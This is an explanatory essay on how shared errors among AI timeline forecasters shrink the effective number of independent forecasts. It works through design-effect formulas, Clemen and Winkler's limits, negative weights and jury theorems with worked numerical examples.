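# Correlated errors and the effective number of independent AI timeline forecasts

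## What does it mean for AI timeline forecasts to be independent?

An AI timeline forecast is a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Thousands of people have made such forecasts, and most readers see them summarized as a single figure, usually a median. The confidence that figure deserves depends partly on how many people made the forecasts and whether they would all be wrong for the same reason.

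Suppose ten people each forecast the arrival year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do the intellectual work that people do. Nine of them have read the same report, whose author expects AGI in 2032, and their answers run from 2029 to 2035. The tenth has not read it and answers 2050. The median falls in or near 2032, and nine of the ten answers are within three years of it. But if the report's author overestimated how quickly computer chips will get cheaper, all nine readers probably made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker support for 2032 than it looks. Asking ninety more readers of the report would only repeat the mistake. The tenth person cannot have picked it up from the report, but that answer has little effect on the median, which would be the same if the answer were 2080.

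The tenth person's independence doesn't make him right. He may have missed the report because he knows nothing about AI, and someone who picked a year at random would be fully independent. The nine readers still used some judgment of their own, since each decided how far to trust the report, and one or two may have found a flaw in it and adjusted their dates. The ten dates amount to fewer than ten pieces of evidence, but it isn't obvious from the dates how many fewer.

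### Where the forecasts come from

An aggregate is one forecast computed from many. The median of ten dates is a simple example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) computes a more elaborate one from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out.

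Timeline forecasts come from four kinds of source. The first is surveys of researchers. The second is forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, and the site publishes a community median. In August 2025, the median for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, from 1,741 forecasters, and by July 2026 about 1,900 people had answered. The third is explicit models, in which an analyst writes down assumptions and computes a distribution from them. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which compares the computation that AI developers can afford with estimates drawn from brains and evolution. The fourth is judgements that individuals and small teams publish without a formal model, such as the AGI forecast by eight members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong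 track records.

These four overlap. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed ten well-known forecasts, sorted them into models and judgements, and noted that the people making judgements may use the models as inputs. The list includes both Cotra's model and a personal forecast that she derived from it. Holden Karnofsky, whose personal forecast is also there, drew on several of the listed models. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also took part in the forecasts for the AI 2027 project, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Epoch AI's staff weighted the ten forecasts by how far they trusted each one before averaging them, but such weights don't measure overlap, because an analyst can rate two forecasts as highly credible without noticing that they are largely the same forecast.

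### AGI, TAI and HLMI

A date also needs a milestone, and forecasters use at least three.

AGI has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined it for its expert panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Samotsvety forecasters used a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which questioners try to expose the machine, against a top-5% human who can consult experts. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters change their minds, used a loose common definition, that most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer, and acknowledged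 that this was a stretch for some of the people on its chart.

The milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". These tasks include wiring a house and performing surgery, so HLMI appears to be a harder target than an AGI that only has to master desk work. The definition concerns feasibility, so HLMI could arrive before anyone adopts the machines.

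Transformative AI (TAI) usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever mix of abilities causes the change.

Forecasts often treat the three as near-equivalents, and Epoch AI cautions that an aggregate across them combines predictions of slightly different things. Different definitions can also make forecasts look more independent than they are. Two people who have read the same report may give 2032 for desk-work AGI and 2040 for HLMI. A reader might take the eight-year gap as a sign that they thought the matter through separately, even though they differ only in the question they answered.

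### Common error and individual error

Suppose that AGI, under one fixed definition, arrives in 2040, and that four readers of the report with the 2032 date forecast 2028, 2031, 2033 and 2036. Part of each forecast's error comes from the report, whose date is eight years too early, and all four readers share that part. The rest of the error is specific to each reader.

| Forecast | Total error (years) | Common error | Individual error |
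|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | −12 | −8 | −4 |
| 2031 | −9 | −8 | −1 |
| 2033 | −7 | −8 | +1 |
| 2036 | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| Average: 2032 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

If *T* is the true date, *c* the common error and *eᵢ* the individual error of forecaster *i*, then each forecast is *T + c + eᵢ*, and the average forecast is *T + c* plus the average of the *eᵢ*. Individual errors fall on both sides of zero and tend to cancel. They cancel exactly in this example because the numbers are invented. With real forecasters, some individual error remains in the average, and its typical size halves each time the number of forecasters quadruples. Averaging does not reduce the common error *c*. Taking the median doesn't help either, since the median of the four dates is also 2032.

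The spread of the dates reflects only the individual errors, not the shared one, so four forecasts that all fell within a single year could still be eight years off.

Whether an error is common depends on who is in the group. If four more people joined who had relied on a different report that was four years too late, the average error of all eight would shrink from eight years to two, because only half the group would now share the original error. This is a reason to seek out people like the tenth forecaster, provided that they know something. But recruiting more people can't remove some common errors. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would delay AGI worldwide, and even forecasters who had never shared a source would all turn out to be too early.

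Real AI forecasts have already shown this kind of one-sided error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. He had himself forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more bullish than most forecasts, but AI systems had reached 94% by September. These misses were not independent, because mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenues all rose with the same acceleration, so a forecaster who underestimated one was likely to underestimate the others. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But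 pooling the three groups' forecasts would not have removed the error about AI progress, because all three groups erred in the same direction.

### Two senses of independence

Averaging forecasts needs probabilistic independence, which means that learning the size of one person's error gives no reason to change one's expectations about anybody else's. People often defend a survey or an online poll by saying that the participants answered separately, but that is a claim about causal independence, meaning that no participant influenced another. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a tempting mistake to infer probabilistic independence from causal independence. The entry discusses voters, who can cast secret ballots and still err together because they heard the same misleading witness.

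If the nine readers work in separate rooms, never speak, and submit their dates in sealed envelopes, their forecasts are causally independent of one another. But if we learn years later that the first reader's date was twelve years too early, it becomes more likely that the report was misleading. If it was, the other eight dates were probably too early as well. The first reader's error is therefore evidence about the others' errors, even though no reader influenced another. The report is a common cause, meaning a factor that influences several forecasts even when the forecasters never interact.

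The same reasoning explains why the resulting correlation is usually positive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one person's success makes it more likely that the shared evidence was sound, which raises the chance that others succeeded, and one person's failure lowers it. Errors that systematically offset each other would help, but common causes seldom produce them.

For forecasts to be independent, their errors must be independent, though the forecasts themselves may agree closely. Two people with excellent and entirely separate information about AI would name nearly the same year, because both would be near the truth. Agreement can come from a shared view of the facts or from a shared mistake, and only knowing how the forecasters reached their dates helps to tell which.

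### Common causes of timeline forecasts

Shared evidence is the plainest common cause. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish among them had put only a 50% chance on its arrival before 2029. They had several reasons for the change, but by their own account the biggest was a single report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near 1.3, the case for 2027 weakens for every one of these forecasters at once.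 (They are also colleagues who write together, so they lack causal independence too.)

Forecasters share concepts as well as facts. They think about AI progress in terms of the same few quantities, such as training computation and benchmark scores, and a habit of misreading those quantities can spread as easily as a wrong number. Todd attributes part of his own error to such a habit. He had been treating a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, but on the kind of curve that these scores follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone else who read the charts this way would have erred in the same direction, even without reading Todd's work.

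The wording of a question affects everyone who answers it, even if they never confer. Grace and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing their respondents. They asked half of them in which year the probability of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the first wording put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The gap was even larger when the researchers asked about the full automation of all occupations instead of all tasks. The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Some of that gap may arise because the occupations group first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, but the researchers say they cannot account for the gap.

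Anyone who designs a forecasting question therefore faces a tradeoff. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* counts it as a big advantage of Metaculus that everyone there forecasts the same question, and this does make their dates easier to compare. But if the question's wording shifts forecasts earlier or later, it shifts the whole crowd's forecasts in the same direction.

Finally, deference means moving one's forecast towards another person's because that person holds it. This is a form of influence, but when many people who have never met defer to one prominent figure, that figure is also a common cause of their forecasts. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected, but had not measured, that what people in his community of AI-risk researchers and enthusiasts knew about timelines came from about ten people, while everyone treated everyone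 else's date as a separate impression. In a reply to the post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They said that smart people they trusted believed it, and when he questioned a couple of them further, he traced the belief to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the agreement of more than a dozen people had added little evidence beyond his own opinion.

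AI systems are a newer source of influence on forecasters, and one that doesn't require a prominent person. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) draws attention to forecasters who privately consult the same AI system. The system is authoritative and always available, and many people can use it without knowing that others do too.

### What goes wrong when a reader counts heads

Suppose that individual errors about AGI have a typical size (a standard deviation) of ten years. If 1,900 forecasters had only individual errors, the average of their dates would typically miss by less than three months. Treating 1,900 forecasts as independent implies this level of precision, which hardly anyone believes a crowd can achieve. If the forecasters also share an error with a typical size of five years, their average typically misses by about five years, whether there are 1,900 of them or a million. Statisticians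 express this loss of precision as an effective number, which is how many independent forecasts, each as accurate as the actual ones, would have an equally precise average. In this invented example, the effective number is about five.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so no AGI forecast has resolved and nobody can score one. Forecasters therefore cannot find their shared errors by waiting for outcomes, as they soon could on most subjects. A good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI timelines. An analyst who wants to know how much error timeline forecasters share has to work from indirect evidence about how the same sorts of people have erred on other questions and which sources they relied on for this one.

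A large sample and a narrow confidence interval can make a forecast look more reliable than it is. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the previous one, so the confidence interval around its HLMI curve was narrower. Grace and colleagues explain that this reflects better knowledge of what the average respondent thinks, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged. The interval describes uncertainty about researchers' opinions and doesn't account for errors they share about when HLMI will arrive.

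## How many independent forecasts is a correlated group worth?

The hypothetical crowd of 1,900 forecasters above was worth about five independent ones. The calculation behind that estimate uses the number of forecasters, the typical size of one forecaster's error, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

### The effective number

Let σ² be the variance of one forecaster's error. If errors average zero across possible outcomes, σ² is the average squared error and σ is the typical size of an error. Let ρ be the correlation between two forecasters' errors. Suppose for now that every forecaster has the same σ and every pair has the same ρ, which statisticians call exchangeability.

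The error of the average forecast is the average of the *n* individual errors. Squaring it produces *n* terms in which someone's error multiplies itself, each with an expected value of σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which it multiplies somebody else's, each with an expected value of ρσ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

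As people join, the (1 − ρ)/*n* term shrinks and the ρ term stays the same. When each error is the sum of a common error and an unrelated individual error, ρ is the share of the variance from the common error. In the invented crowd, the common error had a typical size of five years and the individual errors ten, so σ² was 25 + 100 = 125 and ρ was 25/125, or 0.2.

Write *n*_eff for the effective number. An average of that many independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/*n*_eff, and setting this equal to the variance above gives

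*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

As *n* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,900 forecasters | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,900 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a group of ten, but it reduces the effective size of a crowd of 1,900 by about 95%. With a correlation of 0.2, four forecasters reach half the ceiling of five independent forecasts and 36 reach nine-tenths of it, so any further forecasters together add at most half an independent forecast.

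*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the "design effect" that the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. A pollster learns less from ten interviews on one street than from ten interviews on ten streets, because neighbours resemble one another.

If individual errors follow a bell curve, the median of a large group has a variance of about σ²[ρ + 1.57(1 − ρ)/*n*]. This differs from the formula for the mean only by the factor of 1.57, which increases the part of the variance that shrinks as the group grows. The floor is still ρσ².

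Researchers who use AI models as judges can test this arithmetic by comparing the verdicts with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models the same items to classify and found a mean error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *RoPoLL* (2026) used the ceiling to predict when adding judges would stop helping. The correlation between its judges averaged 0.49 on two datasets, which limits a panel of any size to the worth of about two independent judges. In practice, the benefit of adding judges fell off at around three.

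### Clemen and Winkler's limits

The classic treatment for forecasters is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They assumed that the sources' errors are jointly normal, building on a model for pooling dependent opinions from Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). They found that a set of dependent sources gives the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

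They also considered the value of the information to a decision maker, who can get as close to the answer as they like by consulting enough independent sources. When sources are positively dependent, the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number can leave the decision maker well short of perfect information. For example, if σ is ten years and ρ is 0.2, an infinite crowd still misses by about four and a half years.

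Weighting the forecasts differently can't get past this limit if the forecasters are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one forecaster's accuracy or correlations from another's. The best weights are then equal, so no other weighting improves on the plain average.

The result surprised people enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) published a short note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, to make it intuitive. They asked how much an additional expert contributes when that expert's errors correlate with those of the experts already consulted, and the answer is "usually very little". They explained it with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to how much the data vary in the direction from one to the other. A gap of one year therefore counts as larger when the data vary less in that direction.

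Two forecasters' dates can be plotted as a single point, with one date on each axis. The pairs of forecasts that might arise for a given true date form a cloud of points. If the true date were a year later, both forecasts would on average be a year later too, so the cloud would move up the diagonal. An analyst has to detect that movement to tell the two true dates apart. The cloud is round when the forecasters' errors are independent. When the errors correlate positively, the forecasters tend to be early together or late together, which stretches the cloud along the same diagonal and makes the movement harder to detect.

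The squared Mahalanobis distance of a one-year movement equals the precision (one divided by the variance) of the best combination of the forecasts. For one forecaster it is 1/σ². For two it is 2/[σ²(1 + ρ)], or 1.25/σ² when ρ is 0.6, so the second forecaster adds as much precision as a quarter of an independent forecast. Correlation also narrows the cloud at right angles to the diagonal, so an analyst can measure the forecasters' disagreement very precisely, but if the two are equally accurate, their disagreement carries no information about the date.

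### Crowds made of groups

Real crowds rarely have one correlation throughout. People who work in the same office or read the same newsletter probably share more error with each other than with outsiders. For an equal-weight average of equally accurate forecasts, the general form is

*n*_eff = *n*² / ΣΣρ_ij,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between the errors of forecasters *i* and *j*, and the double sum runs over every ordered pair, including each forecaster paired with himself at a correlation of 1. The earlier formula still gives the right answer if ρ stands for the mean correlation across all pairs of different people.

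Suppose 60 forecasters form three groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6 within a group and 0.2 between groups. Each forecaster's row of the correlation matrix adds up to 20.4, made up of 1 for the forecaster, 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 for the rest of the group and 40 × 0.2 = 8 for the other two groups. The 60 forecasts are therefore worth 60/20.4, or about 2.9, independent forecasts.

Three people, one from each group, would be worth 2.1 independent forecasts, so the other 57 add only 0.8. Doubling every group to 40 people raises the total from 2.94 to 2.97. Adding 20 people from a fourth group, as correlated with the existing three as those are with each other, raises it to 3.3. Recruiting from a new group therefore helps more than recruiting any number of extra people from the old ones. But with a correlation of 0.2 between groups, the total can't exceed five, however many groups are added.

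The effective number also depends on how evenly the forecasters are divided among the groups. If 50 of the 60 belonged to one group and five to each of the others, an average that weighted everyone equally would be worth only 2.0 independent forecasts. Giving each group a third of the weight would bring that back to about 2.8.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found this kind of structure in a panel of 21 AI judges from several model families. Some of the judges were the same model with different prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges, though it still outperformed each of its members. Adding another prompt for a model already on the panel helped little compared with adding a model from a new family. But because errors correlated at 0.34 even across families, adding more families could not have raised the panel's worth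 much above three independent judges.

*Optimal Forecasting Groups* examines how to compose a group from types of forecaster who differ in accuracy and in how much error they share with their own type. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority, but in a large group, the type whose members share the least error should dominate, even if they are individually less accurate. This follows from the same algebra, since a large group averages out individual error, however big, but not shared error.

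### Unequal accuracy and negative weights

When forecasters differ in accuracy, equal weights are no longer the best, and the best weights can be negative. Suppose Anna's errors have a typical size of 8 years, Ben's have a typical size of 12, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The weights that minimize the variance are 1.24 for Anna and −0.24 for Ben. If Anna forecasts 2035 and Ben 2045, the combined forecast is about 2032.6, earlier than either forecast.

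Ben's weight is negative because most of his error is a magnified version of an error that Anna also makes. When Ben's date is later than Anna's, the most likely explanation is that something is making both dates too late, and Ben's more so. Anna's date is then probably somewhat late as well, so Ben's date helps estimate her error. In general, the less accurate of two forecasters gets a negative weight whenever ρ exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which here is 8/12, or 0.67.

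However, the optimal combination barely improves on Anna's forecast alone, with a typical error of 7.8 years instead of 8.0. If the true correlation is 0.6 instead of 0.8, Ben's weight should be slightly positive, and the combination with the negative weight has a typical error of 8.5 years, which is worse than ignoring him.

Morrison and Schmittlein also showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results when the errors are nearly exact functions of one another. If Anna's and Ben's errors correlated perfectly, Ben's would always be one and a half times Anna's, and simple algebra would give the exact true date from their two forecasts. For forecasts of 2035 and 2045, that date is 2015. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is absurd because nobody knows the relation between two people's errors that precisely.

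Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, found something similar in real data when they combined forecasts of gross national product growth from four leading econometric models, whose errors correlated at between 0.82 and 0.96. In one case, the four forecasts ran from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%. The "optimal" weights, estimated from the previous five quarters, ran from −2.4 to 3.4 and gave a combined forecast of −9.0%. Weights estimated from 20 quarters still did worse overall than a simple average. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, later blamed this instability for the poor practical record of weights that try to account for dependence. Ignoring correlation when choosing weights therefore did little harm in these data, but ignoring it when judging the combined forecast's precision can do serious harm.

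### Why the spread understates the error

Most readers judge the uncertainty of an aggregate by how much the forecasts differ. The sample variance of the forecasts, *s*², equals half the average squared difference between two of them. Both forecasts are of the same date, so the true date cancels out of the difference, as does any error they share. The expected squared difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so *s*² estimates σ²(1 − ρ) rather than σ².

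Replacing σ² by *s*²/(1 − ρ) in the variance of the average gives

error variance of the average = *s*²[ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/*n*].

An analyst who treats the forecasts as independent keeps only the 1/*n* part. The table shows what that leaves out for 1,900 forecasts with a spread *s* of ten years.

| Assumed ρ | Typical error of one forecaster (years) | Typical error of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|
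| 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 20 |

All four rows describe the same 1,900 dates. Anyone who uses the spread of a large crowd's forecasts as the uncertainty about the date is implicitly assuming that ρ is 0.5. If the real ρ is higher, the true date can easily lie outside a range that contains nearly every forecast.

*On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* makes the same point about published confidence bands, which are much too narrow when the forecaster sets the correlations to zero. *Assessing Uncertainty from Point Forecasts*, by Gaba, Popescu and Chen, derives a correction factor that stretches the spread of a set of single-number forecasts to match the real uncertainty. The factor depends on the number of forecasts and the correlation between them. In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, an article for managers, Gaba treats ten similar experts as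 equivalent to two or three independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.26 to 0.44. He adds that hiring more experts, even an extreme number, doesn't recover the lost information.

Higher correlation can also make a crowd more convincing while making its average less accurate. If σ stays at ten years and ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected spread falls from 8.9 years to 4.5, so the forecasters seem to be converging. But the typical error of a large crowd's average doubles, from 4.5 years to 8.9. This might happen if a persuasive report circulated without making anyone more accurate.

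### Where evidence about ρ can come from

The correction needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from the forecasts alone until the true date is known. In the notation used above, each forecast is *T* + *c* + *eᵢ*, where *T* is the true date, *c* is the common error and *eᵢ* is the individual error. Because *T* and *c* affect the forecasts only through their sum, forecasts centred on 2032 are as consistent with a true date of 2032 and no common error as with a true date of 2040 and a common error of minus eight years. More forecasts would give better estimates of the centre and the spread but wouldn't separate *T* from *c*.

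Even the arrival of AGI would show the size of the forecasts' common error on only one occasion, whereas a correlation describes how errors behave over many. Twenty quarters of data were too few to give Clemen and Winkler stable weights for four models. An analyst of AI timelines has no such history and has to estimate ρ from other evidence.

One way to estimate the correlation between forecasters' errors is to compute it from resolved questions, where the errors are observable. Applying that estimate to AI timelines requires assuming that the same kinds of people share about as much error on a distant, unprecedented event as on next year's inflation. The correlation might well be higher for AI timelines, because inflation forecasters get regular corrections and can learn to distrust a bad source.

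The sources that forecasters used also help in estimating ρ. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats experts whose opinions are dependent because they have seen some of the same information. A simple case shows how overlap produces correlation. Suppose that each expert averages ten equally reliable pieces of evidence with unrelated errors, six shared by everyone and four private. The shared evidence then accounts for six-tenths of each expert's error variance, so ρ is 0.6 and no number of such experts is worth more than about 1.7 independent ones. In practice, nobody can count pieces of evidence this precisely, and forecasters may misremember what persuaded them. But if most of a group names the same two reports, a ρ near zero is hard to defend.

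Analysts can also look for dependence in how forecasts change over time. Lifland and his colleagues all moved their dates earlier within three months, largely because of one METR estimate. If the new dates are better, the size of the shared shift is an estimate of an error they had all been making. If they overreacted, the shift added a new shared error. Either way, it reveals a dependence that forecasts from a single day would not show. A shared shift doesn't prove that a large error remains, though, because well-informed people should respond to the same good evidence in the same direction.

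None of these gives more than a rough range for ρ, but that is still useful because the difference between 0 and 0.2 matters a lot for a large crowd, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 only lowers the ceiling from 2.5 to 1.7.

### Bias, and the precision of a survey

An effective number measures precision and leaves out any error whose direction the analyst already knows. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) states the standard assumption that errors average zero and that correlations between them reflect common information or similar methods. If forecasts are instead known to run late by *b* years on average, the expected squared error of their average is *b*² + σ²/*n*_eff. A crowd with an effective number of 50 and a ten-year bias therefore has a larger expected squared error than a single unbiased forecaster whose typical error is five years.

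An analyst can correct a known bias by subtracting it, which leaves *n*_eff unchanged. Whether an error counts as bias or as correlation depends on what the analyst knows. Before anyone examines the report behind a set of forecasts, its date could be too early or too late, and that shared error counts toward ρ. Once someone shows that the date is eight years too early, the analyst can add eight years to every forecast that relied on the report, and the remaining errors are less correlated. Estimating a bias from past averages is riskier. When Clemen and Winkler adjusted the economic models for their average past errors, the combined forecasts became slightly worse.

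The narrow confidence interval of a large survey, such as the one by Grace and colleagues, reflects only the sampling error in estimating what a profession believes, which is the *s*²/*n* part of the error variance. The *s*²ρ/(1 − ρ) part comes from the error the forecasters share, and surveying every member of the profession would not reduce it.

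## What do the jury theorems and the diversity prediction theorem promise when errors are shared?

People who trust large crowds often appeal to jury theorems, which concern votes between two answers, and the diversity prediction theorem, which concerns averages of numbers.

Jury theorems apply to timelines because a median date is the outcome of a majority vote. Suppose each forecast of 2035 or earlier counts as a yes vote on the question "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" If the number of forecasters is odd, their median is 2035 or earlier exactly when a majority votes yes.

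### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the original jury theorem in 1785. His independence premise is that whether one voter is right has no probabilistic bearing on whether the others are. His competence premise is that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is above one half. If both premises hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 100%. (The group needs an odd number of members to rule out ties.)

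The votes then behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If *p* is 0.6, the share of correct votes in a large group will be close to 60%, which is a majority. The majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. So if 101 people each had a 60% chance of being right about "AGI by 2035?", their majority answer would almost certainly be right.

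Voters don't need to be equally competent for a large group to do well. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved in 1989 that as a group grows, the majority's probability of being right approaches 100% if average competence is above one half and zero if it is below. In a small group, the majority can be right more often than not even when average competence is below one half. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and two are always wrong, average competence is 48%, but the majority is right 51% of the time because three correct votes are enough.

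However, adding members can make a group less reliable if the newcomers are much less competent than the existing members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems points out.

### When the evidence may be misleading

Suppose everyone who votes on "AGI by 2035?" has read the same evidence. With probability 0.8 the evidence is sound, and each reader has a 0.7 chance of voting correctly. With probability 0.2 it is misleading, and each reader's chance drops to 0.2. Readers interpret the evidence separately, so their votes are independent given whether the evidence is sound or misleading.

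A reader's overall competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as before. The majority's reliability is not.

| Number of voters | Independent votes | Votes based on shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

When the evidence is sound, about 70% of the votes are right, so the majority in a large group is almost always right. When the evidence is misleading, only about 20% are right, and the majority is almost always wrong. Adding readers therefore raises the majority's reliability toward 0.8, the probability that the evidence is sound, but not beyond it. The two kinds of group hardly differ until they have more than about a dozen members, so someone testing Condorcet's theorem on small panels could easily miss the problem.

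The effective number from the previous section doesn't carry over to majority votes. Two readers are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.40, compared with 0.36 if they were independent, which gives a correlation of one sixth. An average of quantities with that correlation is never more precise than an average of six independent ones. But a majority of seven independent voters with a competence of 0.6 is right only 71% of the time, and it takes 17 to reach 80%. The two measures differ because a majority vote ignores the size of the margin. A drop from 70% of voters being right to 60% would shift an average but not change the verdict.

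### Independence and competence pull apart

The conditional jury theorem adapts Condorcet's theorem by holding fixed whatever the voters share. Its premises are that votes are independent given the relevant facts, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, whatever those facts are. The conclusion is the same as Condorcet's, including that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

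Whether votes are independent depends on which facts one holds fixed. Most versions of the jury theorem fix only the correct answer. This removes the dependence that arises when one answer is easier to recognise than the other. For example, if the signs of an early AGI were easy to spot and the signs of a late one were not, voters would tend to be right together whenever AGI was in fact coming early. But fixing the answer doesn't remove the dependence that comes from shared evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, imagines learning the correct answer and then finding that 99 of the first 100 voters got it wrong. The most likely explanation is misleading evidence, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too, whereas under the independence premise the 99 errors would have no bearing on the last vote.

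One can go further and hold all the common causes fixed, including the evidence. The votes are then independent, but the competence premise fails because it now has to hold even when the evidence is misleading. In the example above, competence would have to exceed one half in both cases, and in one of them it is 0.2. The two premises are logically consistent, since both would hold if the evidence were never misleading, but few real questions are like that.

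Dietrich traces the trouble to two ways of thinking about probability, which treat a question either as fixed, with all its circumstances, or as drawn at random from some class. If "AGI by 2035?" is treated as fixed, nobody can check whether the voters are competent. An observer who sees that the published evidence strongly favours yes may infer that nearly everyone will vote yes. The voters' competence is then close to 100% or close to zero, but the observer can't tell which without knowing whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Dietrich suggests that checking the voters' competence may be even harder than answering the question.

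Competence is much easier to defend on the random-draw view. People are probably right more often than wrong across all the yes-or-no questions they consider, since misleading evidence is the exception. Dietrich adds that systematic incompetence is unstable, because anyone who noticed being wrong most of the time could reverse every answer. But noticing this requires feedback, and forecasters have not yet had any on AGI questions. The votes are also not independent on this view, because they all vary with the quality of the shared evidence, which differs from question to question.

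Condorcet's conclusion doesn't follow from the claims that "forecasters are usually right" and that "they made up their minds separately once the evidence was in", even if both are true. The first claim is about many questions and the second is about one, so they use different probabilities. A defender of large crowds can easily switch between these probabilities without noticing.

### Bigger, but not infallible

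Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a competence-sensitive jury theorem that avoids this conflict. It still assumes independence given all the common causes, and it weakens the competence premise. Competence may fall below one half on some questions, but it must be at least as likely to lie above one half by any given margin as to lie below it by the same margin. For example, competence of 0.7 must be at least as likely as competence of 0.3. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

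The 0.7 and 0.2 example doesn't satisfy the new premise, because competence is sometimes 0.2 but never 0.8. It would satisfy it if misleading evidence lowered competence only to 0.3. Reliability rises with group size even in the original example, so the premise is sufficient for that result but not necessary.

Something like it is needed, however. Suppose that the evidence is as likely to be misleading as sound, and that competence is 0.8 with sound evidence and 0.4 with misleading evidence. Average competence is again 0.6, and the correlation between two votes is again one sixth. But the majority vote of a large crowd is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about half the time. A single voter, who is right 60% of the time, does better than a crowd of a million, because a single voter still has a 40% chance of being right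 when the evidence is misleading.

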